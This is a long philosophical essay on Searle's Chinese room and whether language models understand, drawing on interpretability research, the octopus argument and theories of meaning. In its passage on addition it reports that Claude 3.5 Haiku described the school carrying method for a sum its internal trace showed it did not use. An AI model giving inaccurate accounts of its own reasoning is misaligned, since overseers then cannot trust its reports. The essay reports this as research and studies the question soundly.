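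In a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett suggested imagining a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff, instead of a person with bits of paper. Searle replied that even a system of that size has no way of attaching meaning to its symbols. He was right that size alone isn't enough, because even an enormous rule book could produce unintelligent answers.

Ned Block described such a rule book in 1981, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. For a conversation of any fixed length, there are only finitely many sensible things to say at each turn. Suppose programmers store a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation. The machine looks up what has been said so far and prints the stored reply. Philosophers now call this machine "Blockhead", though Claude Shannon and McCarthy had suggested something similar in 1956. It would pass the Turing test, yet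 Block thought it plainly had no intelligence. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers.

Functionalists can accept this, because Blockhead lacks the inner states they think matter. A reader who pictures Searle's rule book as a giant table may therefore be right that it doesn't understand, but that intuition isn't evidence about a program that works out its answers. Even the toy rule book was not such a table, because its second rule is to look for 焦 anywhere in a story. That rule covers any number of stories, though it gets some wrong.

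In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) argues that the rule book can't be just a table. A Chinese speaker can ask for the sum of any two numbers, such as 7,823 and 4,567. There are infinitely many such questions, so no finite table can list all the answers. A finite book that answers them all must include a method, such as adding column by column and carrying the one.

Strictly, a bounded conversation doesn't require this. Nobody can ask about a number that takes longer than a lifetime to write, and native speakers make mistakes with long sums too. But the table would still be impossibly large. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>400</sup> strings of 100 words, which Choi compares with the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

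The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Complexity theory studies how quickly the resources needed for a task grow with the task's size. If a conversation grows from 100 words to 200, the table grows from 10<sup>400</sup> entries to 10<sup>800</sup>. A program whose work grows with the square of the length would need only four times as many steps. Aaronson suggested that this difference between exponential and polynomial growth might matter philosophically, because someone could deny that the table understands but accept that an efficient program giving the same answers does.

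Choi turns the contrast between a table and a method into a measure called intelligence density:

intelligence density = log<sub>2</sub>(number of independent outputs) / length of the system's description in bits.

A table for multiplying single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log<sub>2</sub>(100)/700, or about 0.01. Larger tables have even lower densities. A multiplication algorithm can answer ever more questions without getting longer, so its density increases without limit. Choi says a system of this kind *knows* its domain, and concludes that Searle's axiom about syntax and semantics is false wherever we can specify which answers are correct.

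This conclusion depends on Choi's definition of meaning as selecting and ordering functions to produce correct outputs. By this standard, a simple program for long multiplication counts as knowing multiplication. Searle would say it calculates without understanding, as his desk adding machine did. The operator could also carry digits by their shapes, just as he matched 焦. The arguments about complexity therefore correct a misleading picture of the rule book, but Searle had said from the start that his critics could choose any program.

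### The operator's point of view

Hofstadter treated point of view as a setting separate from the five knobs. The operator and the simulated Chinese speaker can both tell us whether they understand, but Searle has us listen only to the operator. We identify much more easily with the operator, who is our size, speaks our language and works at our pace, than with the simulated speaker, a woman whose answers might arrive once a century.

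Hofstadter agreed that nobody masters a language by following rules in English for handling meaningless marks. People who learn Chinese well come to hear its meaning through the sounds, and he thought this required deep changes in their concepts. Following the program in the room doesn't change the operator's concepts in this way.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Larry Hauser (2002) questioned the operator's report that he understands nothing, and accused Searle of a Cartesian bias. Descartes argued that he could exist without a body because he could imagine himself without one. Searle similarly concluded that he understood nothing because that seemed obvious to him. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but Hauser thought the operator might be an exception.

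The operator may understand Chinese without being aware of it, but his introspection isn't the only evidence that he doesn't. He can't tell us in English what the Chinese story was about, and he won't duck if someone shouts a warning in Chinese. Searle accepted in 1980 that he might discover he was a competent speaker of Mandarin, but said this would at least require showing that he unconsciously knew the meanings of many Chinese expressions. A critic who thinks the operator understands Chinese has to explain why this supposed understanding affects nothing he does apart from following the rule book.

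Cole offers a better objection to relying on the operator's point of view. He imagines that each neuron in an English speaker's brain is conscious but can think only in Chinese. Each one feels neurotransmitters arriving from its neighbours, fires, and releases neurotransmitters onto other neurons. The neurons are right that none of them understands English, but wrong to conclude that their combined activity can't produce someone who does. The operator may be just as poor a judge of whether anything besides himself understands Chinese, though Searle can reply that neurons have causal powers that symbols on paper lack.

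The choice of words can also influence our judgement. Dennett had said that he understands English but his brain doesn't. Searle found this as implausible as saying "I digest pizza; my stomach and digestive tract don't." In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett pointed out that how absurd this sounds depends largely on the verb. If we change "digest" to "enjoy", the remark sounds sensible, because people enjoy pizza and stomachs don't. But neither example shows whether understanding is more like digesting or enjoying.

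### Changing what we mean by understanding

In his 1980 comment, Block objected that Searle's argument depends on intuitions that certain things don't think, and that evidence can override such intuitions. He also suggested that we might need to revise our concept of understanding. People once counted whales as fish because of how whales look and live, but biology gave good reason to classify them as mammals. Similarly, if science found that people and certain robots belonged to the same natural kind, our reluctance to say that the robots understand might be a habit worth giving up.

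Pinker thought that Searle was merely exploring facts about the English word "understand", which people hesitate to use outside stereotypical cases. He mentioned a science fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think, because our heads are full of meat. Our disbelief that machines can think may be no better as evidence than the aliens' disbelief about us.

Redefining "understand" can also make the question too easy. In 1978 Schank explained that by "understand" he meant that SAM could build a linked causal chain representing the events of a story. SAM could do this, so it understood in that sense. But Searle asked whether it understood as a human reader does, and meeting a technical definition doesn't settle that.

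Searle gave a similar reply to the proposal that science might revise the concept. He wrote in 1980 that even if a future science placed thermostats and people on a single continuum, people would still have beliefs in the present sense of the word and thermostats wouldn't. He is right about changes in what a word means, because renaming something doesn't change it. But Block's robots might turn out to share whatever understanding consists in. We would then be discovering a fact about the thing we already call understanding, as chemists discovered that water is H<sub>2</sub>O.

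### Searle and Dennett on plain facts

Searle appealed to incredulity. In his 1982 review of *The Mind's I* for The New York Review of Books, he described a computer made of millions or billions of old beer cans, connected to levers and powered by windmills. It runs a program that simulates thirst, and at the end a can pops up reading "I am thirsty". He asked whether anyone could suppose the machine was literally thirsty.

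Dennett replied that a physical computer has real powers of control and can, for example, run an oil refinery rather than just simulate running one. Searle had told him that even a machine made of beer cans, if it were fast enough, might in principle control everything a human body does. Dennett asked what further power a brain could have, and where its effects would show up if not in behaviour. Searle answered that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed while working quite differently inside.

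The locomotive example shows that Searle's position is coherent. But an engineer can explain which differences between the locomotives matter, and Searle couldn't do the same for brains and beer cans.

Searle had already answered the charge about intuition in his 1980 replies to commentators. "It is a plain fact about me that I don't understand Chinese," he wrote, and being given rules for handling meaningless symbols doesn't change that fact. He thought his argument drew the logical consequences of such facts and didn't depend on what people feel inclined to say. He relied on the logical distinction between syntax and semantics.

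Searle and Dennett returned to the subject in The New York Review of Books in December 1995, after Searle reviewed Dennett's *Consciousness Explained*. In Dennett's account of the dispute, Searle trusted "time-tested intuitions", while Dennett was looking for an apparently obvious intuition that would turn out to be false. Searle denied that the existence of consciousness was a matter of intuition. He had asked readers to pinch their forearms and notice the pain. He argued that we can be wrong about where a pain is but not about whether we are having conscious experiences, because here the appearance is the reality.

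In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett argued that Searle's real subject was consciousness, and that Searle never considered meaning without it. Searle replied that the operator doesn't understand Chinese at all, consciously or unconsciously, because syntax isn't enough for semantics.

This reply weakens Searle's appeal to plain facts because, as Harnad recognised, the operator can't rule out unconscious understanding just by reporting that he isn't aware of any. The operator's failure to respond to Chinese outside the rule book is better evidence that he doesn't understand it, but it is evidence only about him.

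### How philosophers answered in 2020

In the 1995 exchange, Dennett wrote that the argument was popular with non-experts, although "just about everyone who knows anything about the field dismissed it long ago". A survey of professional philosophers gives a rather different impression. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world on 100 questions, including "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" (as worded in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*).

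According to SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), 67% of respondents answered that the room doesn't understand, 18% answered that it does, and about 15% gave neither answer. The blogger, who thinks the room understands, was disappointed.

The result shows that Searle's verdict on the room is common among people who study such questions professionally, so it isn't just a beginner's reaction. It doesn't show how many of them accept his argument. The Churchlands agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese but rejected the argument, as could anyone who thinks that understanding requires a different kind of program or a robot body. The question is also ambiguous, because "the room" could mean the operator, the whole system or a mind that the program creates.

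The survey's figures on consciousness suggest that many philosophers do combine these views. SelfAwarePatterns reports that 33% of respondents were functionalists about consciousness. Only 18% thought the room understands, so if similar people answered both questions, at least 45% of the functionalists didn't say that the room understands.

The Point's *Where the Light Is Better* notes that the survey's main stated aim is sociological. A poll can measure how widely philosophers share an intuition, but if the room misleads people, it may have misled most of the respondents too. Bourget and Chalmers ran the survey in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, when few respondents could have had a long conversation with a machine.

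## What the rule book contains when it is a large language model

Searle let his critics choose any program they liked, so they can hand the operator a large language model. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how such a model turns text into more text. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. A common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The operator's work would go roughly like this:

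1. He finds the number of each Chinese token on the strip and copies out the long row of figures, called a vector, that the rule book lists for it.
2. He adjusts each vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. This step, called attention, brings in context. In an English text, the vector for "bat" might lose its connection with animals if "baseball" appeared earlier.
3. He multiplies the result by another table of figures, adds up the products, and repeats steps 2 and 3 through many layers, with new tables each time.
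4. From the last vector, he works out a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.
5. He picks a token, writes it down, adds it to the text and starts again.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, 没, 吃 and 不, and their scores are 5, 3 and 2. The operator raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to each score, which gives 148.4, 20.1 and 7.4. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. He can take the most likely token or use dice to choose among them. Either way, he looks at Chinese characters only at the beginning and the end, and does arithmetic in between.

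### How long it would take

A model with 70 billion parameters has 70 billion numbers in its tables. For each token, the operator multiplies by nearly every number once and adds the product to a running total, which comes to about 140 billion operations. At one operation a second, without stopping, he needs about 4,400 years to produce one token. This estimate leaves out some of the work of comparing tokens in step 2, which grows with the length of the text.

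The man in the room also has to process the question before he can answer it. If the story of the burnt hamburger and the question about it total 40 tokens, he will write the first token of his answer after about 177,000 years. At 1,000 numbers to a page, the tables fill 70 million pages. The instructions for using them would fit on a few pages and contain nothing about Chinese or hamburgers.

The operator understands no more Chinese than he did with Searle's original rule book. He may even have fewer clues, because the toy rules at least had him look for 焦, and now he mostly sees decimals. His ignorance counts against a language model as much as it counted against Schank's program, which is not at all if it shows only that the operator himself doesn't understand.

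### Rules that nobody wrote

Schank's group wrote SAM's restaurant script, but a training program sets the figures in a language model's tables. The program starts with arbitrary figures and uses them to predict the next token of a real text. It then changes each figure slightly in whatever direction would have made the prediction better, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and to give answers that human raters prefer. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains that models learn their own strategies during training, and these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers."

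This is a problem for Schank's suggestion that the understanding belongs to whoever wrote the rules. Millions of people wrote the training text, but none of them wrote a rule for answering questions about hamburgers, and no engineer could point to the numbers that produce 没吃.

The fact that the rules come from training makes less difference to Searle. The operator could also do the training by hand, guessing tokens, subtracting and correcting figures, and he would end up with an excellent rule book that he couldn't read. Searle's argument is about whether running a program is enough for understanding, wherever the program came from.

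When the rule book is a large language model, we can't find out what it contains by asking its authors. Some people infer from the training task that it can contain only statistics about which words tend to follow which. Keller and Eisenmann think this inference rests on misconceptions about optimisation. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, similarly argue that we can learn little from the task about how a model accomplishes it. To find out, researchers have to examine the numbers in the rule book.

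### Texas and the opposite of small

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. Its individual units are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute for parts of the network that is easier to interpret. The substitute has 30 million "features", many of which become active for one recognisable thing, such as Texas. The researchers traced which features activated which others for a given prompt, then checked the trace by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

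One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". This suggests the model did more than recall a memorised sentence. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step route.

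In the room, this experiment would mean replacing some of the figures on the operator's worksheet. He would then hand out the name of a different city without noticing that the answer had changed.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Searle had said the operator's English and Chinese subsystems were not even remotely alike. In this model, much of the same machinery handles both languages, though Searle would have said it understands neither.

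In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to produce a particular word later. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the model answered 大 ("big"), but the patterns for the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in its middle layers. Replacing these with the patterns for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"). In another test, the researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt.

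Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a single replacement of "France" with "China" that changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. But in 192 tests of this kind, which also used months, animals and numbers, the replacement succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. On 50 two-step questions, replacements produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

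Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they had chosen their examples from the successes. The experiments are good evidence that a model can work through an unstated intermediate step, but they don't measure how often it does.

### A board the model never saw

The best-known earlier evidence comes from Othello, a game in which each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". The training set contained 20 million randomly generated games, according to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026). The model was never given a board or the rules, but *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that more than 99% of its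 moves are legal. It can't have just memorised them, because it also played legally after an opening that Li's group had left out of its training.

Li's group used probes to test whether the model kept track of the board. Probes are small separate programs designed to read a fact from a model's internal activity. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activity by a weight, then adds the products and a constant. If the activity is (3, 1, 1), the weights are (1, 0, −2) and the constant is 0.5, the score is 3 + 0 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. A positive score might mean that a disc is on D6.

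Linear probes did badly at first. More complicated probes got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong, but they might have been computing the board themselves rather than reading it from the model. Neel Nanda and colleagues answered this objection by looking for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", which made linear probes nearly perfect. Both groups also altered the model's internal record of a disc, and the model then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is better evidence than any probe score, because it shows that the model's moves depend on the record.

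Later researchers have mostly confirmed the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all had learned the layout of the board. But Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, warns that a good probe score may reflect only what can already be read from the input. The experiments that altered the record of a disc are less open to this doubt.

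Cao and colleagues found that the probability of an illegal move stays low but rises to about 7% late in the game. They also describe a serious criticism by Vafa and colleagues, who found that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. When they replaced even a small fraction of the model's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. A probe may therefore find the board in a model that doesn't consistently use it.

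### Tables, methods and tricks

Beckmann and Queloz think that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects. A model has conceptual understanding when it connects different descriptions of one thing. For example, researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activated for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they greatly amplified this feature, the model described itself as the bridge. A model has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects such concepts into facts and keeps track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. A model has principled understanding when it replaces a collection of facts with a rule that produces them.

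Their main example of principled understanding is a network that learned clock arithmetic like that in Kaernbach's experiment, but on a clock with 113 hours, so that 55 plus 71 makes 13. The network first memorised the sums in its training set and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through that set, it began to answer nearly all new sums correctly.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to represent each number as a turn around a circle. To add 55 and 71 modulo 113, it combines a turn of 55/113, about 175 degrees, with a turn of 71/113, about 226 degrees. The total is 401 degrees, which is 41 degrees past a full circle, the position of 13. The network does this on several circles at different speeds and combines the results to pick out one answer. Training had replaced something like Block's giant lookup table with a method, although no one had given the network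 a definition of addition.

The procedures in larger models are less tidy. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another stores the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the trace showed no such procedure.

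Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some of which amount to understanding and some of which are shallow tricks. The tricks can also interfere with the better mechanisms. Researchers found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. Models are less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are absurd, for example that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions.

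People use tricks too, and most adults know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15, so the patchwork doesn't prove that a model understands nothing about addition. But it weakens any inference from right answers to understanding, since a model can reach right answers in different ways. It also means that the same model may understand one sum, in Beckmann and Queloz's sense, and merely recite the answer to the next question.

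### Wright's semantic space

The writer Robert Wright thinks language models have "fatally undermined" the Chinese room. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, he argues that Searle's rule book only converts one string of meaningless symbols into another, whereas a language model places words in a "semantic space" according to their meaning. In an example with two dimensions, lethality and speed, he places a rattlesnake at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). A real model uses thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings end up close together.

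Wright expects a defender of Searle to object that these positions relate words only to other words. He answers that many models now also process images, so a user can point a phone at an apple and the model will identify it. He leaves open whether models experience anything. He takes "understanding" to mean using information-processing structures that are functionally comparable to those that matter for understanding in the human brain, and he thinks language models already have some of them.

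The argument doesn't refute Searle, because the rule book in his story could contain a semantic space. SAM already had internal structure, in its scripts and causal chains, and Searle still thought it understood nothing.

We can put Wright's map in the operator's rule book, which then lists 响尾蛇 at (8, 3), 老虎 at (10, 10) and 蝎子 at (5, 2). The operator calculates that the distance from 响尾蛇 to 蝎子 is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, and from 响尾蛇 to 老虎 is √(2² + 7²), or about 7.3. He now knows which symbols are close together, but not that any of them refers to an animal. Adding a camera gives him more numbers, as it did in the robot.

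A defender of Searle can say the same about every finding in this field. The Texas feature is a pattern of numbers that affects other numbers, and researchers call it "Texas" because they can read the texts that activate it. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly define a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state behind the data, such as a board position. Searle would ask who reconstructs it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which argues that Othello-GPT learns an internal model of the game, also relies on Othello players' convention for matching each move token to a square.

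Even with this reply, Searle's original description needs revising. He said that the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", which poorly describes a system in which swapping the Texas feature for the California feature changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento. The result also depends on more than the researchers' labels. If they had mislabelled the California feature "Ohio", they would have expected Columbus but still got Sacramento.

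McCarthy imagined a scientist matching a computer's memory structures to statements about the world, and researchers can now do part of this. But a brass model of the solar system also has parts that correspond to real things, and moving its Moon changes the dates on which it shows eclipses. Nobody thinks the brass model understands astronomy. Whether the structure in a language model is more than this kind of correspondence depends on what gives an internal state its meaning.

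### Theories on which the findings count

Beckmann and Queloz connect the findings with several theories of meaning. The table sets these beside Searle's later view, which ties meaning to consciousness.

| Theory | What gives a state its meaning | Relevant finding |
|---|---|---|
| Functional role | Causes and effects that explain the system's successful behaviour | Changing the Texas activity changes the capital |
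| Selection history | The job for which evolution or learning preserved it | Training strengthens features that improve predictions |
| Structural match | Relations among states that mirror relations among things, and that the system uses | Probe directions for neighbouring Othello squares lie close together |
| Searle's view | A connection with conscious experience | None of these experiments tests this |

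The evidence is strongest for functional role, because researchers have repeatedly changed a state and observed the effect. It is weaker for structural match. Beckmann and Queloz found the grid of the Othello board in the probes' directions, but they did not show that the model uses this arrangement. Li's group had found a fainter grid even with probes trained on random data derived from the moves, so the method may have produced some of the grid pattern.

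Searle can accept every experiment and still reject all three of the other theories. The researchers who replaced "spider" with "ant" took no position on whether their models experience anything. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. If he is right, Searle asks too much of machines, and what researchers find inside a machine is direct evidence about whether it understands.

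The selection-history theory gives a model's training an importance it didn't have in Searle's argument. If a printing error produced the same 70 million pages of figures, the operator would hand out the same answers, but on this theory the figures would mean nothing, like the states of the robot copied by chance. Someone who holds the theory can agree with Searle that a program alone is never enough for meaning and still think that the trained model's states have meaning.

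## Whether a model trained on text can mean what it says

Searle's operator gets his rule book from other people, whereas a language model gets its rules from text. This raises the question, which Searle left aside, of whether anyone could learn what words mean from text alone. In *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper on natural language understanding, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story about an octopus to argue that this is impossible.

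### The octopus and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't visit the islands, but it is so good at spotting patterns that it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

In the version in Bender (2024), *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, the octopus handles small talk well. When A admires a sunset, it replies that the sunset looks like a lava lamp. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it writes "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did after similar messages. A is satisfied only because she assumes that someone meant it. Finally,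 a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no useful answer, but the bear eats A before she can discover that she isn't talking to B.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. It is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* might be "Open the window!" and *i* the speaker's wish for a particular window to be open. To understand *e* is to work out *i*. Their argument comes to this:

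1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. Text on its own contains only the expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it.
4. So a system that learns only from text can't learn meaning.

The third step is the most doubtful. What people write depends partly on how the world is, so text carries traces of things outside it. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, yet it learned to track the state of the board. Bender and Koller accept that models pick up a "reflection" of meaning in this way, but they don't count it as meaning. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the octopus thought experiment is most persuasive if we assume that only causal or informational links to the world can make a symbol about something.

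In 2023 Bender put a person in the octopus's position. She asked whether someone who knows no Thai could learn to understand it alone in the National Library of Thailand, with unlimited time and access to every book except those with pictures or writing in any other language. The person would notice which strings tend to occur together, and might eventually write convincing Thai. They might also guess which marks are page numbers, but that guess would rely on what they already knew about books.

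The library resembles Harnad's all-Chinese dictionary, and both it and the octopus resemble Searle's room. But they support a different conclusion:

| | Searle's room | The octopus | The Thai library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rules come from | Programmers | Patterns in the messages | Patterns in the books |
| How good the answers are | Perfect | Good until the bear appears | Possibly fluent |
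| What would bring understanding | No program of any kind | Contact with what the words are about | Pictures, translations or a teacher |

The octopus has a brain, so Searle could credit it with thoughts of its own, even though it doesn't know English. It might learn English by spending time on the islands. Similar experience wouldn't help the operator in the Chinese room, since Searle held that linking the program to a camera wouldn't produce understanding either. Someone could therefore accept Searle's argument and still think the octopus might work out English, or accept the octopus argument and still think a program with a camera could understand.

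### How the predictions fared

Searle granted from the start that the answers could be perfect. Bender and Koller noted this but argued that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019, what someone chased by a bear and holding only sticks should do. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Given a longer prompt, it suggested punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They also asked it to continue "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They argued that this problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

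This was already wrong when the octopus paper appeared in July 2020. Two months earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text and could add two-digit numbers almost without error after a few worked examples. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, and models have passed five-minute Turing tests. Van Duijn and colleagues describe systems that also reason, browse the web, and write and run code.

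The octopus had also read very little. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) asks what would have happened if it had tapped the transatlantic internet cable as well and read the world's web traffic for 20 years, including a great deal about bears. Bender and Koller had already argued that more text would make no difference, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But the octopus might learn a method for producing replies, as the small network did for sums on its 113-hour clock when it stopped memorising them.

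In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) interprets Bender and Koller's original claim as saying that harder questions would necessarily expose the octopus, and recommends that students work through the counterarguments. But according to the blog post *To Dissect an Octopus*, Bender has said that the point was what is missing from the input, not whether the octopus could fool anyone. This version of the claim is compatible with the success of current models, but no test of a model's answers could count against it.

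Bender and Koller had left themselves a similar defense in the case of translation. They wrote that if models that had studied two languages separately, without any translated examples, learned to translate as well as models trained on translations, then either their conclusion would seem to be false or accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If we can say that any task doesn't require understanding once a model has mastered it, the octopus argument no longer predicts anything.

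### Meaning as relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, denied that meaning has to be a link to something outside language. They applied conceptual role semantics, the theory that Rapaport developed for computers in general, to language models:

1. Even for many concrete words, what a word refers to is not the most important part of its meaning.
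2. The most important part is how the concept is related to other concepts.
3. A model's internal states can be related to one another in the same ways.
4. So a model's words can have at least part of their meaning without any contact with the world.

Their example for the first two steps is a postage stamp. A country's stamps could be made of clear glass, too small to see, or bigger than a house, and they would still be stamps because of how they are connected with letters, payment and delivery. A model that rates it as likely that people put stamps on letters to have them delivered has learned part of a stamp's role.

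The third step needs more than similar vectors. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that distances between word vectors match people's judgements of similarity fairly well, but notes that the theory traditionally also requires sensitivity to inferences. For example, "hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences, but someone who knew only that wouldn't know that a thing can't be both.

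The theory should work best for logical words, which don't refer to anything. To mean "and" by a word is roughly to infer "it is cold and it is wet" from its two halves, and either half from the whole. But *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that even a model's "and" has no meaning, because words have literal meanings only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, which models lack. Piantadosi and Hill could reply that this just assumes a rival theory of meaning.

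*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a less question-begging objection, that even a theory of meaning based on inference requires some interaction with the world. Part of knowing how to use "this is a cat" is being ready to use it when a cat walks in. A text-only model can infer what follows from the sentence but can't detect when a situation calls for it.

### Borrowing reference from a community

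Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms. He had picked up the word from a community in which some people could tell the difference. Names work similarly: we can talk about Aristotle because a chain of speakers connects our use of the name to him. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that applies this idea to language models:

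1. A speaker's word can refer to something the speaker has never met and couldn't recognise, if the speaker's use of it derives in the right way from a community that uses it for that thing.
2. Language models get their words from such a community.
3. Their use of the words derives from it in the right way.
4. So their words can refer.

This is a good answer to the objection that a model can't refer to bears because it has never seen one, since most people who talk about elms or Aristotle are in much the same position. Even the octopus might refer to bears by copying the word from A, though it couldn't recognise a bear.

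The third step is open to dispute. Putnam intended to use "elm" as other people do, and it isn't clear that a model intends anything. Learning a word from the right community may not be enough to refer with it, since a parrot could pick up the name "Aristotle" from a philosopher without referring to Aristotle.

Searle could accept Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion that a model's words mean something. The word "elm" on a photocopied page refers to elms, and nobody credits the photocopier with understanding. This is derived intentionality, and he never denied that a computer's symbols have it. Bender (2024), in *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, uses the example of a sign that reads "Dogs must be carried". The sign has a meaning, but the communicative intent behind it belongs to the people who put it up. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument can establish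 that a model's *words* mean something, but a further argument is needed to show that the model means something by them.

### The vector grounding problem

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière tried to supply such an argument. Harnad had asked how symbols could have a meaning of their own. They asked the same about the vectors inside a language model and called this the vector grounding problem. People use "grounding" for several things, including links to the senses and to other speakers, but they thought that the central question was what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. They relied on the historical theories of content that others had applied to frogs and robots:

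1. A state is about something if it carries information about that thing and the system's history has preserved it for doing so.
2. A model's states carry information about the world, because people's experience of the world shaped the text.
3. Some training, especially training on human feedback, preserves states because they help the model get things right about the world.
4. So some of the model's states are about the world.

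If this is right, a model needs neither a camera nor a body for its states to have content.

Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that human feedback makes much difference to a model's semantic abilities, since earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. He thinks it mainly controls what the model puts out. But on a historical theory, why a state persists matters as well as where it came from. An existing state could gain a new function if later training kept it because it led to true answers.

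It is harder to show that the training rewards truth. Human raters prefer answers that seem right to them. If they share a mistake about, say, what bears eat, the training will favour states that reproduce the mistake. Perhaps the function of those states is to please raters, not to represent bears. Feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion would make the third step more convincing.

### Thinking without senses

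Chalmers argued that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that has never sensed anything but can still do mathematics or reflect on its own existence. If so, a language model's lack of senses doesn't show that it can't think.

The conclusion follows, but it is modest. Chalmers stipulates that his pure thinker thinks, so the example is no evidence that a language model does. And a being that can think about prime numbers might still be unable to think about hamburgers.

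*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024) addresses this last worry by testing how well models grasp what written language looks like. It compares them with Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every fact about the colour red but has never seen it. Mary is missing something, but she surely understands a good deal of what she reads and writes about red, so the comparison supports Chalmers as much as his critics.

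Defenders of language models also point to people who are deaf and blind, as Rapaport did with Helen Keller. In her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2026), Bender objects that nobody has shown that models have inner lives like people's. She is right that we already know Keller had a mind, while we are still asking whether the model has one. Keller also had touch, taste and smell, so she didn't rely on thought alone.

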